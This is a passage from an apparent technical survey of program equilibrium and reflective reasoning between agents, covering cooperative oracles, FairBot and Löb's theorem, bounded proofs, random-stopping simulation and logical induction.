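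The deterministic copies avoid this because they settle on one action. Once they always cooperate, neither observes how the other acts when it defects. Each keeps its belief that the other would defect too, because that belief is an off-policy prediction that is never tested.

Exploration would test the hypothesis that the copies have identical deterministic policies. Suppose each copy independently defects at random in 1% of rounds. Eventually one defects while the other cooperates, which rules out the hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis that the copies explore independently does not restore the correlation between their actions. Once an agent is confident that both policies cooperate 99% of the time, it interprets its own defection as random exploration and still expects the other to cooperate, so it should defect deliberately.

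So random exploration lets an agent learn that it can swim, but also removes its reason to cooperate with a copy. The agent could avoid this by conditioning on the action its policy recommends before randomization, but the histories in this framework record only the actions taken. Meulemans and colleagues leave embedded agents that explore for future work.

### Cooperative oracles and superrationality

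Some researchers have tried to get cooperation from the choice of oracle instead of from the agent's beliefs. Garrabrant's cooperative oracles choose among the consistent sets of answers. Suppose two programs each query the oracle about whether the other cooperates with probability above 1/2, and each then takes the action predicted for the other. The answers are consistent if both cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability 1/2. A cooperative oracle would choose mutual cooperation.

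As *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* explains, this selection works only when there is more than one fixed point, so it cannot help causal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The selection is meant to be Pareto optimal, so the definition must specify whose goals count. If every program's goals counted, each program would have a counterpart with opposite goals, and every outcome would be Pareto optimal. The proposal therefore uses a stratified version, which considers only the players that a computation refers to. If two players refer only to each other, a third party who wants them both to defect has no influence.

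The post *Cooperative Oracles* relaxes this definition so that the limit of a sequence of acceptable outcomes is also acceptable, which fixed-point arguments require. A commenter objects that the definition treats dependence as all or nothing. If the third party must give 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one of the two players and can choose which, everyone's utility depends on everyone's actions. The third party's wishes then count in full, and many bad outcomes become optimal again.

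According to *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, the existing proofs for cooperative oracles concern players' strategies, while the usual existence proof for reflective oracles concerns tables of oracle answers and program outputs. The post extends the cooperative proof from strategies to functions, but a convexity problem arises beyond that point. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and extends it from two players with two moves each to any finite number of players and moves. Garrabrant has since stopped working on cooperative oracles. Wyeth suggests that evidential agents facing their own copies would probably want a cooperative oracle, but has not studied the combination.

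Superrationality, a term coined by Douglas Hofstadter, is a different decision rule for symmetric games. Each player assumes that all equally rational players will reach the same conclusion, and so chooses the strategy that would be best if everyone used it. If both players cooperate with probability s in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each earns (1 + s)/3 on average, so superrational players choose s = 1. If each player instead earns 1 when their choices differ, superrational players toss coins and do no better than copies making identical oracle queries.

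An oracle alone cannot justify the assumption that players will think alike. In the post *reflective oracles and superationality*, an agent can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability by binary search. The agent learns from this estimate what the other program does, but not whether it would have chosen differently if the agent had. A superrational agent has to assume that connection or, like an embedded Bayesian agent, infer it from its beliefs about universes. Agents can instead cooperate by proving theorems about each other's source code.

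### Foundation models as joint predictors

Meulemans and colleagues see foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current AI systems, as a practical counterpart to the joint mixture. These networks predict the next item in a sequence, whether that item represents an observation or an action, so a single network can provide both the self-model and the environment model. Many AI agents also share a base model, so they may be functionally similar. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this similarity could help the agents coordinate with little communication.

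However, foundation models don't learn the way an embedded Bayesian agent does. The agent updates its beliefs on one unbroken history, while developers train foundation models by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes. Later training with rewards typically uses the predictive model only to initialize the policy, then improves the policy on past data instead of predicting how other agents will change. Whether training can make a network approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior is an open problem. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will usually lack a grain of truth, and they do not know how much of the theory's benefit would remain without it.

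## Constructions that use no oracle: proofs, random stopping and logical induction

Programs can also reason about one another without an oracle, but their predictions are weaker. A program can search for a proof of what another program will do, or simulate it and stop the chain of nested simulations at a random point. It can also assign probabilities to mathematical statements about programs and improve those probabilities over time.

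### Program equilibrium

Most work on proofs and simulation concerns program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player could do better by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 2/3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1/3, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Even a causal decision theorist can endorse submitting CliqueBot, because the opponent's program reads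 the submitted code before acting, so the choice of program affects what the opponent does.

Program equilibria can produce many other outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that the players can get any average payoffs that independent strategies could produce, provided that each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum is 1/3. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.8. The first player accepts this because the other program would respond to any change to the first player's program by always defecting.

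Comparing texts is fragile, since two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by a single space. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In the interview, Oesterheld recalls that many programs in a tournament around 2014 looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and that the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model AI agents whose code is open to inspection, including language models that follow prompts written by the players. The players would rarely write identical programs, so they would need a way to predict behaviour from unfamiliar code.

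### Löb's theorem and FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to face the usual regress, with each waiting for a proof about the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do. At first, all of them either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

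The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ means that PA proves φ. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it already proves. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

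The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential statement:

1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, by a method like the one behind Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ. Any proof of ψ also yields a proof of □ψ, so PA proves φ. This argument can be written out in PA, which therefore proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 2 gives □ψ → φ.
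4. The result of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Their code guarantees that □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches therefore find a proof, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

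The argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems share a suitable core.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem to derive the program equilibrium between two FairBots. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that defects against FairBot earns 1/3 and one that cooperates earns at most 2/3, so neither player can gain by replacing FairBot.

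The result depends on which proof the program looks for. If each program instead searched for a proof that the other defects, and cooperated only if it found none, both would defect, by the same theorem. The interview also describes a program that cooperates with itself without relying on Löb's theorem. It searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The proof is immediate when the opponent is a copy, because both halves of the statement then mean the same thing.

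Critch argues that FairBot also poses a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Neither printed choice affects the other, so switching one from "cooperate" to "defect" would seem to gain 1/3. But this outcome is impossible, because FairBot cannot find a proof of cooperation for a program that defects against it.

### Computing a match level by level

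Barasz and colleagues generalise FairBot to modal agents, which base their actions only on whether certain statements about their opponents' behaviour are provable. Their analysis uses the fixed-point theorem of provability logic. Suppose a formula F(p) contains the statement p only inside boxes, as □p does. Then there is a formula ψ, without p, for which provability logic proves

ψ ↔ F(ψ),

and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The outcome of a match between modal agents is a fixed point of this kind, so their formulas determine it uniquely. By contrast, a reflective oracle may give the truth-teller program any of three answers.

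We can compute the outcome by giving every statement a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □φ is true there. The values in these matches eventually stop changing, and the final values describe what the programs actually do. Two FairBots cooperate at level 0, so they also cooperate at level 1, and likewise at every later level.

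A more interesting match involves PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to correct what they see as FairBot's main weakness. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2/3 when it could earn 1. PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent.

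In the level method, the second condition is true at level n if the opponent defects against DefectBot at every level from 1 to n − 1. The results are:

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot and FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | both cooperate | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | both cooperate | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | both cooperate | defects |
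| 3 and above | defects | both cooperate | defects |

PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. The stronger axioms are necessary because, if PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot at level 0 would make PrudentBot defect from level 1 on, and FairBot would defect from level 2 on.

Barasz and colleagues argue that it is fair to exploit a program that always cooperates. They point out that many things fit this description, including a cold virus that could make its host sicker but doesn't. People owe the virus nothing in return, because it does not respond to predictions of what they will do.

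**Matching Pennies.** Proof search may also find nothing. Suppose the first player shows heads only if it finds a proof that the second shows heads, and the second shows tails only if it finds a proof that the first shows heads. The first player shows heads at level 0 and tails at levels 1 to 3, while the second shows tails at levels 0 and 1 and heads at levels 2 and 3. The final result is tails against heads, so the second player wins. Neither player finds a proof, so the outcome depends entirely on the default actions in their code. Reflective agents would both randomise here.

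Barasz and colleagues also found no satisfactory definition of an optimal modal agent. If two modal agents ever act differently against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to cooperate with some FairBot-like programs that rely on sufficiently strong axioms.

### Proofs of limited length

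Since no program can search through infinitely many proofs, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. The theorem makes two main assumptions about the proof system:

- It can write the number k in about log k characters, and it allows abbreviations.
- There is a function E such that whenever φ has a proof of at most k characters, another proof of at most E(k) characters establishes that fact.

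Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable length limit that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Let □p(k) mean that p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If the system proves that □p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The bounded search succeeds because one general proof covers every large k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, while FairBot's limit grows in proportion to k. Critch expects E to grow only linearly in proof systems designed for easy checking. If so, f would only need to grow faster than log k. FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters therefore cooperate with each other once k is large enough, though the theorem gives no practical estimate of how large k must be.

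Critch extends this to programs with different code and proof limits, if each program allows longer proofs for longer opponents. If E is linear, adding 7ℓ² characters to the limit for an opponent of length ℓ is enough, which is 7 million characters for a 1,000-character opponent.

A search up to such limits would take far too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters. A cleverer search might find the relevant short proofs, but for some opponents there may not be any. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

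### Random stopping

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that simulates its opponent instead of proving theorems about it. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one stops at random. The chain goes beyond n levels with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, and its average length is 1/ε levels. If ε is 0.1, the chain runs 10 levels on average and goes beyond 44 less than 1% of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the choice of the one below, so both players always cooperate.

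The program does less well against other opponents. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time and earns 0.3, whereas defecting would earn 1/3. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the loss from 0.033 to 0.003, but two such programs then run an average of 100 levels. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does.

Two of these programs form a program equilibrium if ε is less than 1/2. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. A simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q, and Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the opponent's average payoff is then

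(1 + 2ε)/3 + (1 − 2ε)q/3.

This increases with q when ε is less than 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.1, always defecting earns 0.4 and always cooperating earns 2/3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The deepest simulation is like the first round, in which the program cooperates, and each level above it copies the opponent's previous move. The probability of continuing, 1 − ε, acts as the discount factor γ, so ε < 1/2 corresponds to γ > 1/2, the condition for cooperating with a grim trigger. Oesterheld generalises the method to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

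In Matching Pennies, random stopping can also approximate the mixed equilibrium. Let both players show heads with probability ε, and otherwise simulate the opponent, with the first player copying the result and the second reversing it. If they show heads with probabilities x and y, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x).

For ε = 0.1, the solution is x ≈ 0.552 and y ≈ 0.503, and both approach 1/2 as ε approaches 0. The random depth of the simulation makes the players unpredictable, as a reflective oracle does by randomising at ties. Each simulation is just one sample of what the opponent might do, so the first player still wins only about half the time.

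With three or more players, the method may never halt if each program has to simulate two others. When ε = 0.1, each program starts an average of 1.8 new simulations, so their number tends to grow. The probability s that the method halts is the smaller solution of s = 0.1 + 0.9s², which is 1/9.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this growth but may not reveal whom to punish. The simulated opponent may be defecting only because the third player defected in a simulation that the opponent ran.

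Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise the program simulates all the programs at every smaller count, by removing numbers from the start of the sequence. The simulations are therefore at most T levels deep, and the programs halt with probability one. They can produce every combination of payoffs that independent strategies allow and that gives each player more than the minimum it can secure.

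A program that is guaranteed to halt can still be slow. If three programs repeat every simulation from scratch, a count of 10 leads to about a million runs (4¹⁰). The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that even Oesterheld's original program can take a long time. Cooper and colleagues also prove that programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without shared random numbers.

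### Logical induction

A perfect Bayesian cannot be uncertain about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that fact follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so the Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them.

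Logical induction treats the probabilities of logical statements as prices in a market. Every day the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies they must compute in time polynomial in the day number.

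A trader exploits the market if the plausible value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. A value is plausible if it is consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. The main theorem, stated in the shorter account *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), is that a computable logical inductor exists for any computable process that publishes theorems.

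Prices in such a market come to reflect any pattern that a trader could profit from. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n tends to 1, even if running the program on input n takes far longer than n days. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is 7" tends to 0.1.

**A fixed point of prices.** The prices depend on what the traders will do, and the traders respond to the prices. Suppose a trader bets on the statement "my price today is below 0.8", buying one share when the price is below 0.8 and selling one otherwise. This trader trades at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that small changes in price cause only small changes in the order. For example, a trader might buy 10 × (0.8 − price) shares, which means it buys one share at a price of 0.7,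 sells one at 0.9 and does nothing at 0.8.

Suitable prices are a fixed point of the map that adds the number of shares the trader orders to each statement's current price and replaces any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearer limit. The map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. At a fixed point, the trader buys a statement only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0, so it cannot profit, whatever turns out to be true.

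A day's strategy involves only finitely many statements, so a program can find an approximate fixed point that keeps the trader's profit tiny. The algorithm applies this method to a single trader that combines the polynomial-time traders and gives each one a budget.

For any rational number p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be the self-referential statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows. To see why, let p be 0.8. If the price were 0.79 or less on infinitely many days, the statements for those days would be true, and a trader could buy them for a profit of at least 21 cents per share. If it were 0.81 or more on infinitely many days, the statements for those days would be false, and a trader could sell them for a profit of at least 81 cents per share. Continuous strategies can approximate both trades, so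 the prices must converge to 0.8.

Each of these statements is definitely true or false, unlike the output of the liar program with a reflective oracle, which is random. The prices fall so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of it they are on. The fraction of true statements keeps returning to values near 80%.

With p = 1/2, the truth values of χ₁, χ₂, … form an opposing sequence like the ones that defeat every estimable predictor. The market's prices approach 1/2, so its penalty grows by about 1 bit per statement. Computing a price exactly would reveal whether the statement was true, so if a program could compute each price in polynomial time, a trader could use it to exploit the market. Every logical inductor must therefore take more than polynomial time to compute its own prices. A logical inductor's limiting prices dominate Solomonoff's mixture, but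 they are only limit-computable.

**Self-trust.** Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to forecast its own prices, except when a price is too close to the boundary in question. Its current price for a statement also converges to its own forecast of the later price, so it does not expect its beliefs to change in a predictable direction. The self-trust theorem says roughly that

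P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, given that the later price of φ will be above 0.95, the current probability of φ is at least about 0.95.

This cannot hold exactly for every statement. If φ is the statement that its own later price will be below 0.5, then φ is false whenever that price is 0.5 or more. The precise theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a gradual one, which gives partial weight to prices near the threshold.

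These results concern future beliefs, not future actions. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions. An agent that used the algorithm's prices to choose actions could still make the sink-or-swim mistake, because if the agent never jumps, no trader can profit by correcting the forecast of what would happen if it did.

The learning guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on the rate of convergence are poor. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. Even a pattern learned "by day n" may take very long to learn, since computing one day's prices may take an enormous amount of time.

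### Comparison with reflective oracles

The methods differ in what they predict and what they require:

| Method | What it predicts | What it needs from the other program | Running time | Effect of small changes in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | Whether an output probability is above or below a threshold | Its code, which may call only the same oracle | No program can even estimate the answers | None if the program halts and there is no tie |
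| Proof search | A certain answer, or nothing | Its code, and behaviour simple enough to prove | Exponential in the proof length for a plain search | None if a short enough proof shows that the versions are equivalent |
| Random stopping | A sample of the other program's action | Code that it can run to the end | 1/ε levels on average with two players | None if the behaviour is the same |
| Logical induction | A probability that improves over time | A description of its code, and usually similar cases to learn from | Computable, but more than polynomial | None in the long run if the versions are provably equivalent |

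Robustness to small changes in code still lacks a standard definition. In the interview, Oesterheld notes that most papers on program equilibrium prove only that their programs form Nash equilibria, and argue informally that some are more robust than others. Barasz and colleagues do prove that modal agents respond in the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike, which CliqueBot does not.

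FairBot and Oesterheld's program also follow fixed rules, whereas agents with a reflective oracle compare utilities. In a program game, the person who submits the program compares the utilities, and the program only has to carry out a conditional promise.

According to the forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Löb's theorem had made it hard for an agent to trust its own future reasoning, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly overcame this obstacle by moving from proofs to logical inductors and reflective oracles. But in doing so they also lost the form of cooperation that the theorem makes possible.

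Random stopping suggests a way to recover cooperation with a reflective oracle. Suppose two programs each use the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is then consistent, including 0. If each instead cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise matches the other's probability, the shared probability c must satisfy

c = ε + (1 − ε)c,

and the only solution is c = 1. Each program then cooperates because of a rule in its code, whatever its beliefs about the other's origin, and neither has to run a simulation. But the programs still need a shared oracle, and only a resource-limited one would be computable.
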